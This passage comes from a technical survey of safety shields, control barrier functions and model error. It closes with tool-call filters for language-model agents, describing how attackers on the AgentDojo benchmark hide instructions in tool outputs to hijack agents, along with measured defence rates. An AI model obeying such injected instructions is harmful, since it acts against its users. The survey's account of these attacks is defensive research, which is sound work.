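In Obstacle, the envelope prevents most of the failures but leaves the agent stuck in four episodes out of five. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the agent can wait for help, as a warehouse robot can but an aircraft in flight can't. An older shield that tracks which states are possible, but not how probable they are, did worse on TaxiNet, where it found no safe starting point and blocked almost every run from the first step. On a pole-balancing task whose observations nearly identify the state, all the shields that could run did about equally well. The envelope required too much computation to run on that task or on a fourth task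 with 344 states.

The intervals remain valid if the agent visits some states more often than they appear in the dataset, because each interval describes the errors in one state. They don't cover a change in the errors within a state. If all the labelled images show a dry runway in daylight, adding more such images narrows the intervals but gives no information about the errors in fog.

Observations can also be correct but late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) addresses this problem, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, builds the worst-case delay into the safety game. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation. For the robot that drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second, a reading two tenths of a second old may overstate the distance by 20 centimetres, so the filter has to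 start braking at a reading of 0.8 metres instead of 0.6. When several corrections are safe, Cano Córdoba's shield ranks them by how robust or how controllable the resulting situation is. He tested such shields in the driving simulator Carla. The guarantee depends on the maximum delay, so an overloaded network that delivers data later than assumed can invalidate it.

### Shields that update while they run

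A shield with wide intervals stays cautious even if the agent gathers plenty of new data while it runs. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses such data to revise the model. Its shield can override the controller of a traffic light. At first, the shield treats all changes in the queues as equally likely. It then counts what happens after each setting of the light and divides each count by the total to estimate the probabilities. A shield computed from the new estimates replaces the old one on a fixed schedule, so the system can adapt if, for example, an accident on the motorway sends cars into side streets.

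The method assumes that the possible transitions are known, and it minimises average penalties, such as those for unevenly filled queues, without enforcing a strict rule. A temporary error therefore adds some waiting time. Such an error would matter more in a shield against collisions, because plain counting reacts slowly to changes. Suppose a queue overflowed in 1,000 of the last 10,000 steps, and an accident then makes it overflow in every second step. After 1,000 more steps, the estimate has risen only from 10% to about 14%.

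*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that keeps a strict safety guarantee while it refines its model. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. When the driver commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the strongest braking command, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least b = θ_min · B − φ_max, where θ_min is a lower bound on θ and φ_max is an upper bound on φ. From speed v, the train therefore needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop. Before the train runs, an engineer proves once that the shield is safe for any correct bounds. During the journey, the shield measures the train's acceleration and uses the measurements to tighten the bounds.

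Suppose the train travels at 30 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With initial bounds of 0.5 for θ and 0.1 for φ, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4, and the shield must reserve 1,125 metres for stopping. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and the reserved distance falls to 529 metres.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer limits the total chance of error for the whole run, to one in a million for example, and every update uses up part of that allowance. When too little is left for another update, the shield keeps its old bounds. Feng and colleagues also had to prevent the agent from cherry-picking measurements, such as by measuring the brakes ten times and keeping only the result that allows the fastest driving. The choice of measurements may therefore depend on when and where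 the agent took them, but never on their values, and no measurement may count in two control cycles.

In this example, the bounds can only get tighter. That is correct if θ is constant, but if ice halves the train's braking power on the way, the shield still reserves 529 metres when the train needs more than a kilometre to stop. For quantities that vary along the route, such as the slope of the track, the framework has a second kind of bound, which loosens as the train moves away from where the measurement was taken. The engineer has to decide in advance which quantities can change and how fast.

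The safety rule may also be incomplete at the start. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it explores. They compute one shield per possible obstacle beforehand, because computing one for every combination would take too long (20 obstacles have over a million combinations). During the run, they allow only actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave a position with no allowed action, such as when one shield permits only left and another only right. The algorithm removes such positions, then any positions from which the robot can't avoid them, and so on. In their tests, an update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and recomputing the whole shield took up to five times as long.

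A newly discovered obstacle could still be so close that no action avoids it. To prevent this, the shield treats everything the robot hasn't yet seen as unsafe, so the robot must always be able to stay within the area it has seen. The robot keeps using its current shield until it finds a new one that covers its position. This method handles one kind of specification error, an obstacle missing from the list, but it slows exploration. It works for stationary obstacles and relies on a given model of how the robot moves.

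### Comparing predictions with events

A shield can also check whether its model still fits the observed behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) adds a model monitor, a formula that compares each observed transition with what the model permits. For example, if a car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, its speed must rise by 1 metre per second. The agent may take only actions that the proof covers as long as the last transition fits, but after a mismatch it may take any action. Unlike the shield with the paradise state, this one starts filtering again as soon as a transition fits the model.

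They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car, and evaluated the learned policies from 12,848 starting positions. With a correct model and the longest training, the shielded policy never crashed, while the unshielded one crashed from 10,492 positions. The shielded car followed properly from only 473 positions, compared with 72 for the unshielded car, and fell too far behind from the other 12,375. Much of the shielded car's safety therefore came from keeping too far back.

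In a second test, Fulton and Platzer moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model did not allow for. The shielded policy crashed from 5 positions and the unshielded one from 10,561. The result is encouraging, but the disturbances were small and brief, and the rest of the model stayed correct. A lasting change, such as worn brakes, would be a harder test.

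*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) goes further and gives the shield several candidate models. The shield allows an action only if it is safe under all of them, and drops a model once an observation contradicts it. In the water tank example, the pump might deliver exactly 2 litres a second in one model and exactly 3 in another, while people draw between 0 and 1 in both. At first, the agent may open the valve only when the level is at or below 90 litres, the limit for the stronger pump. If the level then rises by 1.5 litres in a second, the shield drops the stronger-pump model and the limit goes up to 93. If it rises by 2.5, the shield drops the weaker-pump model and the limit stays at 90.

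On the car-following task, with an unknown factor that distorted the car's acceleration, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. The safety proof requires the true model to be among the candidates. If it isn't, observations may eventually contradict every candidate. The published algorithm counts an action as safe if no remaining model rules it out, so it would then allow any action, which is the paradise state again. A single faulty reading could also eliminate the true model, and the algorithm never restores a model it has dropped.

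Monitors of this kind detect events that the model rules out, but they take much longer to detect that an event happens more often than the model predicts. Suppose the model puts a brake's failure rate at one in 1,000 uses, and the true rate is two in 1,000. After 1,000 uses with two failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, which still includes the model's value of 0.1%. After 10,000 uses with 20 failures, the interval starts at 0.12% and excludes that value. Some errors, like the faulty gauge in the water tank, produce no contradiction for a monitor to detect.

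### Choosing a fallback after a mismatch

After a monitor reports a mismatch, the system still has to choose its next action. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer allowed any action in this situation, reasoning that a wrong model no longer justifies forbidding anything. This is logical, but it removes the filter when the agent may need it most. They also tried a variant that rewards the agent for returning to states the model describes. With the largest disturbance they tested, the variant crashed from 34 starting positions and the original from 41. That difference is small, and the agent has to learn the way back by trial and error, which is undesirable in a real car.

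Most shields have a fixed fallback action. In Feng and colleagues' train example, the fallback is full braking, and the proof that full braking is enough uses the same equation as the rest of the shield. If the monitor detects that the equation is wrong, the proof no longer supports the fallback either.

A mismatch shows that the model is wrong, but often doesn't show which part. Suppose the water tank's gauge reads 96 litres when the model allows at most 95. If the pump is too strong, the agent should close the valve at once, even though this breaks the three-second rule. If the gauge has started to read too high, closing the valve wears it needlessly. If the valve is jammed open, the command to close it has no effect, and somebody has to switch off the pump. Choosing between these responses requires a model of what can go wrong, which may also be incomplete.

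It helps if the fallback depends on fewer facts than the filter does. An overflow pipe near the top of the tank works even if the gauge is wrong or the valve doesn't respond, as long as the pipe can carry the pump's full flow. Stopping is a similar fallback for a mobile robot, because it doesn't require predicting where the robot would go next. It does assume that the brakes work and that standing still is safe, as it is in most corridors but not on a level crossing.

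The monitor also has to detect the mismatch early enough for the fallback to work. The robot with half-strength brakes moves as its model predicts until it brakes 0.55 metres from the wall, so the monitor can't detect the problem before then. By that point, the robot needs a full metre to stop. A variant of Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method partly addresses this by choosing safe actions whose results would distinguish between the candidate models. For example, the robot could tap its brakes while the wall is still three metres away. If the brakes are weak, the filter can then start braking at a little over a metre. But the algorithm would only choose this test if the designer had included a model with weak brakes among the candidates.

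## Control barrier functions and the cost of wrong dynamics

The water tank's shield works from a list of a few hundred positions, but no finite list covers a robot's continuous motion exactly. Control barrier functions replace the list with an inequality that a computer can check many times a second. The inequality contains a model of how the robot moves, so an error in the model changes which commands the filter allows. In simple cases, one can calculate how far past its limit the robot will go because of the error.

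### The barrier condition

Let x be the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and u the control input, such as a motor command. The usual model is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) describes how the state changes without any input and g(x) describes the effect of the input. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0.

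In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when h does not fall at the set's edge, where h = 0. This leaves open what a filter should do before the system reaches the edge. Some later methods did not let h fall anywhere, which would stop a robot from approaching a wall even from the far end of a hall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the weaker condition that replaced this rule:

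dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The general theory also allows other increasing functions of h that are zero at h = 0.) The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. At worst it decays exponentially, so it never reaches zero.

The model gives dh/dt as L_f h + L_g h · u, where L_f h is the rate at which h changes without any input and L_g h is the effect of each unit of input. In every control cycle, the filter takes the agent's proposed input u_p and solves a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

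minimise ½‖u − u_p‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u ≥ −αh(x).

A proposed input that satisfies the constraint passes unchanged. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach for cars and added the driving goal to the quadratic program as a second constraint.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must not cross a line on the floor half a metre in front of the wall. Let h be the robot's distance to the line and u its speed towards it. Then dh/dt = −u, and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ αh. If α = 1 per second and the agent always proposes 1 metre per second, the filter allows that speed until the robot is a metre from the line. At 50 centimetres the filter allows 0.5 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres it allows 0.1. With α = 2, the filter starts limiting the speed only at 50 centimetres, but the robot then has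 to slow down twice as sharply.

If the robot is already past the line, h is negative and the condition requires it to back up. At 20 centimetres past the line, for example, it must reverse at at least 0.2 metres per second. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set. The shield with the paradise state, by contrast, stops filtering after the first unexpected event.

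### Drift, motor gain and sampling

Now suppose the floor slopes and the robot slides towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second on top of its commanded speed. The filter's model does not include this drift. With α = 1, the robot crosses the line and comes to rest 10 centimetres beyond it, where the filter's command to reverse at 0.1 metres per second cancels the drift. In general, a drift of w carries the robot w/α past the line, so a larger α reduces the overshoot but makes the robot brake more sharply.

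If the designer knows the drift never exceeds 0.1 metres per second, subtracting this bound from the allowed speed restores safety. The filter then requires u ≤ αh − 0.1, so even with the full drift, h falls no faster than αh and the robot stays behind the line. On a level floor, however, the robot stops 10 centimetres short of a line it could have reached safely.

An error in the motor's gain does not push the robot over the line, provided the gain has the right sign. If the robot moves at c times the commanded speed, with c positive, then dh/dt is at least −cαh. The distance still decays exponentially, only at a different rate, so the robot never crosses. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally that the original set stays safe under sufficiently small disturbances that vanish at its edge, while under disturbances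 that persist there the guarantee holds only for a larger set. The gain error vanishes at the line because the allowed speed there is zero, but the drift is as strong there as anywhere else. If the motor is wired backwards, c is negative, and a command to back away drives the robot over the line with the filter's approval.

This argument assumes that the filter adjusts the speed continuously. A digital controller computes a command and holds it for a fixed time T. If the robot drives at the highest allowed speed, its distance from the line after one cycle is (1 − cαT)h, so it crosses the line if cαT is greater than 1. With α = 1 and two updates a second, a robot whose motor runs at the commanded speed covers half the remaining distance in each cycle. If the motor runs at three times the commanded speed, a robot 1 metre from the line travels 1.5 metres and ends up half a metre past it. With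 ten updates a second, the motor would have to run at more than ten times the commanded speed for the robot to cross the line.

Sampling can compromise safety even if the model is right, because the state changes between updates. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) derive safety margins that account for this in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. One formula uses the farthest the state can move between updates. For the wall robot with α = 1, a top speed of 1 metre per second and ten updates a second, it subtracts 0.1 metres per second from the allowed speed, so the robot stops 10 centimetres short. Another formula uses how much dh/dt can change between updates, and its margin is at most half as large. In the wall example this margin is zero, because the robot's speed is constant between updates. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a spacecraft, the smaller margins let the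 controller complete tasks that were impossible with an earlier method.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts a slightly larger safe set. It proves that the system stays inside this set if the error from holding the input is small enough, which a designer can ensure by sampling fast enough.

### Barriers that the brakes can enforce

The wall robot could change its speed instantly, but a real vehicle controls its acceleration, and its brakes have a limit. A valid barrier must therefore ensure that every state satisfying its condition has at least one available input that keeps the vehicle safe. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall has not hit anything but has no such input left, so distance alone is not a valid barrier for a car.

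This requirement is easy to miss in the mathematics. Xu and colleagues note that if inputs can be arbitrarily large and always affect h, then h is automatically a control barrier function. A proof under that assumption may not hold for a real vehicle, whose braking force is limited.

Ames and colleagues describe a way to build the limit into h. The designer picks an evading manoeuvre, such as full braking, and predicts the vehicle's path if it starts the manoeuvre now. The value of h is the smallest distance to danger along that path. For a robot at distance d from the line, with speed v and maximum braking b, this gives

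h = d − v²/(2b).

At 2 metres per second, with assumed braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. The barrier condition limits its acceleration to b(αh/v − 1). When h reaches zero, this limit is −b, the full assumed braking.

Suppose the true braking is only 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If a filter waits until h = 0 and then brakes fully, the robot crosses the line at 1.4 metres per second. With α = 1, the barrier filter begins to slow the robot 3 metres from the line. If the brakes deliver half of every command, the robot still crosses the line, but a numerical calculation puts its speed there at about 0.8 metres per second.

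The weak brakes are also a gain error, but this one breaks the guarantee even in continuous time. The formula h = d − v²/4 is not a valid barrier for the real robot, because at the edge of the supposed safe set the robot needs twice the braking it has. The designer has to change h itself by setting b = 1, which reserves the full 2 metres. If the brakes are in fact as strong as first assumed, the robot gives up a metre of usable space at this speed.

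Another method keeps the distance as h but also limits its second derivative, which depends on the acceleration. Ames and colleagues call this an exponential control barrier function. In the wall example, the condition is that the acceleration may not exceed k₁d − k₂v, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The filter can control the acceleration, but the condition does not guarantee that the brakes are strong enough. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, a robot 3 metres from the line and travelling at 3 metres per second must brake at 3 metres per second squared. Brakes limited to 2 metres per second squared could still stop it within 2.25 metres, but they cannot satisfy the condition.

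### Guarantees for a larger set

The drift example shows that a safety guarantee can survive a disturbance in a weaker form. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) studied this in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* because, in earlier work with barrier functions, small sensing errors had led to vehicles leaving narrow lanes and delays had caused collisions between flying robots. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no theory for deciding how large it should be.

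A system is input-to-state safe if, for any disturbance up to a bound δ, it stays in the set where h ≥ −γ(δ). The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with δ. For the wall robot, γ(δ) = δ/α, which gives the 10 centimetres.

Not every system with a barrier has this property. In an example by Kolathaya and Ames, a state x must stay at or below 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the input. With u = 0, x shrinks, so the system is safe without intervention. If a constant error adds 1 to the input, the rate at x = 2 becomes +2. From there x grows ever faster, without limit, because the system multiplies the error by x². Kolathaya and Ames add an input that is strongest where inputs affect h most. Here that input is −x², which keeps x at or below 2.25 despite the error.

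*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) shows the drawback of such a correction. Its example can be read as a car that approaches an obstacle and must always stay at least one second's travel away from it. An unknown acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared disturbs the car. The designer chooses a number ε, which adds a constant braking term of 1/ε to the input. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the distance by which the car may break the rule from at most 2.25 metres to at most 22.5 centimetres. But with ε = 0.1, the undisturbed car stops 11 metres from the obstacle, when the original controller would stop it 1 metre away.

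Alan and colleagues reduce this drawback by letting ε grow with h, so the correction is strong near the edge of the safe set and weak far inside it. They used the method to design a cruise controller for a heavy truck.

Input-to-state safety still requires a bound on the disturbance to determine how large the enlarged set is. The extra space must also be harmless. A robot that goes 10 centimetres past a line does no damage if the line is half a metre from a wall, but it falls if the line marks the edge of a loading dock.

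### Subtracting a bound on the error

Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, point out that input-to-state safety measures the size of a violation but does not rule it out. A robust barrier keeps the original safe set by assuming the worst error in every cycle. Its condition is

(modelled dh/dt) − ‖∇h‖Δ ≥ −αh,

where Δ is the largest possible error in the modelled motion and ‖∇h‖ measures how steeply h changes with the state. For the wall robot, ‖∇h‖ is 1 and Δ is 0.1 metres per second, which gives the corrected speed limit from before. Robey and colleagues extend the condition to systems that change abruptly, such as a walking robot whose foot hits the ground, and test it on a simulated walker.

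Other robust barrier methods describe model error differently. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) looks for one input that is safe for every uncertain effect within a stated range. *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2021) covers slow actuators and time delays by bounding how the unmodelled part can respond to commands.

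A filter can often use a smaller margin if it estimates the disturbance while it runs. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) compensates for the estimated disturbance and adds a margin only for the error in the estimate. The table applies this idea to the wall robot and shows where it comes to rest if the agent keeps driving towards the line, with α = 1, a constant drift and an estimate accurate to within 0.01 metres per second.

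| True drift | No margin | Fixed margin of 0.1 m/s | Estimated drift plus 0.01 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the line | 10 cm short | 0–2 cm short |
| 0.1 m/s | 10 cm past | At the line | 0–2 cm short |
| 0.2 m/s | 20 cm past | 10 cm past | 0–2 cm short |

The estimate avoids most of the wasted space on a level floor and also handles a drift the designer did not expect. But the designer must now know how wrong the estimate can be. If the robot suddenly rolls onto a steeper slope, the estimate may lag, and the bound of 0.01 may fail.

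Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, construct a filter without first choosing an error bound. They compare two existing corrections. One grows in proportion to the size of L_g h and protects the original set up to a fixed error, with no guarantee beyond that. The other grows with the square of L_g h and guarantees a larger set for larger errors, but in general not the original one. Nanayakkara and colleagues use both at once, with weights γ₁ and γ₂. If the input error d is at most γ₁, the original set stays safe. If it is larger, the system stays where

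h ≥ −(d − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂).

With α = 1, γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.05, the wall robot stays behind the line for any drift up to 0.1 metres per second, and a drift of 0.2 takes it at most 5 centimetres past. On a level floor it stops 15 centimetres short. The engineer can build this filter without knowing the drift, but still needs a bound on it to know whether the robot could go 5 or 50 centimetres past the line.

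### Sensor errors

Most robust barriers assume that the filter receives the true state. Nanayakkara and colleagues treat a state error as an input error, because a wrong estimate changes the command the filter sends. If the wall robot's sensor overstates the distance by 10 centimetres, the filter allows a speed of α(h + 0.1) instead of αh. The robot then stops 10 centimetres past the line, whatever the value of α. Raising α reduces the overshoot from drift, but with a sensor error it only makes the robot reach that point sooner.

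The gradual slowdown softens the impact. If the sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 20 centimetres, a barrier filter with α = 1 that measures h from the wall itself lets the robot touch the wall at 0.2 metres per second. The earlier filter, which braked at the last moment, let it hit the wall at more than twice that speed.

An earlier method, the measurement-robust control barrier function, keeps the system within the original safe set if the designer knows a bound on the state error. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that this function may not exist even when an ordinary barrier function does. Their own function exists whenever an ordinary one does, but only if the inputs have no limits. Real vehicles have limited braking force, so this guarantee does not cover them. The evidence for their method comes from simulations.

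### Learning the error from data

A robot can also learn how its model is wrong. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, write the true rate of change of h as

dh/dt = (modelled dh/dt) + b(x) + a(x) · u.

The term b(x) covers errors such as drift, and a(x) covers errors in the effect of the input. The robot drives, the engineers calculate how h actually changed, and neural networks learn a and b from the difference between that change and the model's prediction. The filter then uses the corrected rate in its quadratic program. Learning these two terms is easier than learning the robot's full dynamics, because the filter depends only on what affects h.

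They first tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limited how far and how fast it could tip. They changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% but left the filter's model unchanged. With this original model, the Segway left the safe set twice. After ten training runs, the filter with the learned terms kept it inside.

The team then tested the method on a real Segway with a limit on how fast it could tip. With the original model, the filter let h fall below zero about three seconds into a run that followed a given speed profile. The team recorded three runs on this profile, trained the networks on them and repeated the test, and h stayed above zero. This shows that the method can correct a real machine's model from very little data. But the robot had to break the limit during training to provide that data, and the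 test used the same profile as the training, so it does not show how well the filter would work with a new route or a heavier rider.

The method also needs the barrier to remain valid for the real machine. Taylor and colleagues assume that the real Segway can stay in any set that the modelled Segway can stay in. They argue that this holds if the real machine has the same actuation capability as the model. The robot with half-strength brakes violates this assumption. Learning would reveal that the brakes are weak, but as long as the filter keeps h = d − v²/4, it can still let the robot reach states from which the real brakes cannot stop it in time. The learned terms have no error bound, and Taylor and colleagues note that errors in them degrade actual safety.

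In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to cases like braking, where the input affects the distance only through the speed. They too assume that the input acts on the real system through the same chain of derivatives as in the model. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) learn the barrier as well as the dynamics, starting from a cautious, hand-designed barrier. Both groups tested their methods in simulation.

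Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) avoid an explicit model in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. Their filter learns a score for each action in each state by trial and error, and it replaces the agent's action if the score is too low. In theory, a threshold of zero separates safe actions from unsafe ones, but the proof requires perfectly learned scores, so in practice they raise the threshold to make the filter more cautious. They demonstrated it on a soft robotic limb that had to stay within a given region. The filter still relies on facts about the world, but these are implicit in the learned scores, so an engineer cannot check a fact such as a braking distance.

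### When no input satisfies the condition

A large enough margin can rule out every input. Suppose the wall robot can reverse at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the designer knows only that the drift is at most 1 metre per second. With α = 1, the filter requires u ≤ h − 1. At 0.3 metres from the line, the robot would have to reverse at 0.7 metres per second or more, which is above its limit. The quadratic program has no solution, but the software still has to send the motors a command.

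Ames and colleagues' program can relax the driving goal when it conflicts with safety. This doesn't help when the safety condition alone requires more than the motors can do. In the wall example, the obvious fallback is to reverse at full speed. For a drone between two obstacles, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so the filter needs a model to choose a direction.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, use the time before the system reaches the edge of the safe region to learn more about its dynamics. Their filter models them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an error range for every state and input. If the error range is so wide that no input satisfies the safety condition, the filter tries inputs that are likely to narrow it quickly.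 They prove that, if the filter takes measurements often enough, there is a high probability that some input will satisfy the condition again before the system becomes unsafe.

The method needs no initial model of the dynamics and no backup controller, but the designer must supply a barrier that is valid for the true system with some margin, a maximum rate at which the state can change, and a bound on the complexity of the unknown dynamics. That bound is hard to check on a real machine. Capone and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter. Near a real wall, an experimental command would also need to be one that causes no serious harm if it is wrong.

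Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, accept a weaker guarantee when the program has no solution. Their filter also changes the proposed input as little as possible, and it keeps the next state safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It estimates the size of random disturbances from past errors and adds a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a robot moves along a line, the estimated standard deviation of the disturbance is 1 centimetre, and δ is 1%. Their simplest formula gives a margin of 14 centimetres after four measurements and 10 centimetres after 100. A sharper inequality gives a margin of 4 centimetres from the same 100 measurements.

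If no input satisfies the condition with this margin, the filter can search for the smallest δ that permits a solution. The operator then knows, for example, that the risk has risen from 1% to 5%. This risk covers only the next step, so it adds up over a run, as does the risk allowed by a probabilistic shield's threshold.

### An aircraft with a terrain map

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, shows how these errors matter in an aircraft in service. The system leaves the pilot in control until the last moment and then takes over completely, so it is not a control barrier function, but it relies on the same kind of prediction as Ames and colleagues' evading manoeuvre. The lowest clearance above the ground along the predicted recovery path must stay positive, and the system takes the height of the ground from a stored terrain map.

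The prediction can therefore fail in several ways. If the navigation unit places the aircraft over the wrong valley, the system compares a correct flight path with the wrong ground. If the aircraft is heavier than the model assumes, it may need more height to pull up. If the map predates a tall mast on a ridge, the system may predict a safe path straight through it.

The margins are also small compared with the speeds. In the May 2016 incident, the aircraft fell at an average of over 900 feet per second, so starting the recovery a tenth of a second late would lose about 90 more feet. Engineers could allow for such errors by making the system pull up earlier, just as a larger drift bound makes the wall robot stop farther from the line. But pilots who fly low on purpose would then get more unnecessary pull-ups and might switch the system off. The designers therefore could not make up for a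 poor map or a poor model of the aircraft simply by adding height.

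## Tool-call filters: fixed rules and model judgement

Filters for robots and aircraft calculate an action's effect from equations of motion. No such equations exist for a tool call, because its effect depends on the software behind the tool. Whether that effect is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Filters for language-model agents therefore rely on rules written for each tool, a model's judgement, or both.

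### One payment through a rule-based filter

Ray's email and payments assistant has a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Once the user revokes its access, it may not send anything more.

Suppose the daily limit is $500 and the assistant proposes to transfer $200 to a plumber. The filter first parses the call into the tool's name, the recipient and the amount, and rejects it if any of these is missing or malformed. It then gets today's date, which the call doesn't contain, from a clock that the agent can't change. Next it checks the history, where it keeps a running total for each recipient and day. The plumber's total for today is $350. The transfer would raise it to $550, so the filter blocks the call. It would allow a transfer of $150 and update the total to $500.

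The revocation rule is even simpler, since the filter only has to store whether the user has revoked access. Only the rule on personal data needs more than lookups and arithmetic.

Even the simple rules contain a world model. The payment limit works only if the transfer tool moves exactly the stated amount, once. If the tool also sets up a monthly payment, the filter's total is wrong from the second month on, which is a dynamics error. If the plumber has two account numbers and the filter treats them as two people, he can receive $1,000 a day, which is a state error. The records the filter reads must also be current. The rule limits what each recipient gets but not the total, so the assistant can send $500 each to fifty people, which is a specification error if the user wanted to protect the account from being emptied.

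### What a filter can enforce before the effect

Ray proves which policies a filter of this kind can enforce exactly, meaning that it prevents every violation and never changes a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. The filter must decide before each action takes effect and can't undo the effect afterwards. It can enforce a policy exactly if and only if two conditions hold. The policy must be a safety property, meaning that every violation is definite after finitely many actions. The filter must also be able to recognise, from the actions so far and the facts supplied to it, whether the next action would complete a violation.

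These conditions are sufficient because the filter can block every action that would complete a violation. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment shows why the policy must be a safety property. When the agent proposes a payment, the filter can't yet determine whether a confirmation will come. Blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed a minute later, but if the filter allows it and no confirmation ever comes, the payment has already been made. The general proof repeats this argument at every step. As long as the actions so far could still turn out to comply, the filter has to allow the next one, so it allows an endless sequence that never complies.

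The monitors in *More Enforceable Security Policies* can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but that only works if the payment can be delayed. Designers can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment. That requirement is a safety property, which a filter can enforce from the history alone.

The theorem assumes the supplied facts are correct. If the filter had reliable information about whether an email contains personal data, it could enforce the personal-data rule as exactly as the other two. In practice a classifier has to supply that fact, and the theorem doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes.

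Ray also shows that some policies are hard to check in advance. If a policy language has two counters that can rise and fall, and its rules can test them for zero, no program can decide for every policy whether it would ever block anything. Every automatic check could therefore miss a mistake that leaves a policy with no effect. A language can avoid this problem if its totals only rise and its rules compare each total only with fixed limits. Such a language is enough for payment limits and revocation.

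### Policy languages

Existing languages for writing such rules differ mainly in how much of an agent's history a rule can refer to. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, conditions to test and an action to take, according to *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Its rules cover one call at a time, according to *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). To take earlier results into account, Progent passes each tool's output to a language model, which rewrites the rules. An attacker who controls some of that output could therefore influence the rules.

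*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses rules written in the database language Datalog. FORGE records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if the email depends, through any number of steps, on both an untrusted document and a secret file. FORGE may block a harmless email if it records a dependency that doesn't exist, or allow a leak if it misses a real one.

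Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in tool outputs. The agent's software repeated the user's request after each batch of outputs, and with that measure alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE's rules reduced this to 0.9%. But when there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

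Sapien writes a new policy for every task. A language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but nothing an attacker could have written, and produces a pattern of permitted calls. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in an amount that appears there. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely. The policies still ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. The policies depend on the tools behaving as documented and on every call passing through the filter. A vague request also produces a broad policy, which may permit harmful calls.

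### LEANGUARD and its proof

Sankar and colleagues go furthest in verifying the filter itself. They write policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. LEANGUARD allows a call only if

- at least one permit covers it,
- every requirement that applies to it is met,
- no prohibition applies to it, and
- the filter could evaluate all of these without an error.

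LEANGUARD blocks the call if a record is missing or unreadable. Its rules can refer to past events, for example by requiring the agent to read a booking before cancelling it. A customer's confirmation is valid for one specific action and can be used only once. LEANGUARD also records each call before the tool runs, so that an agent can't repeat a one-time refund while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

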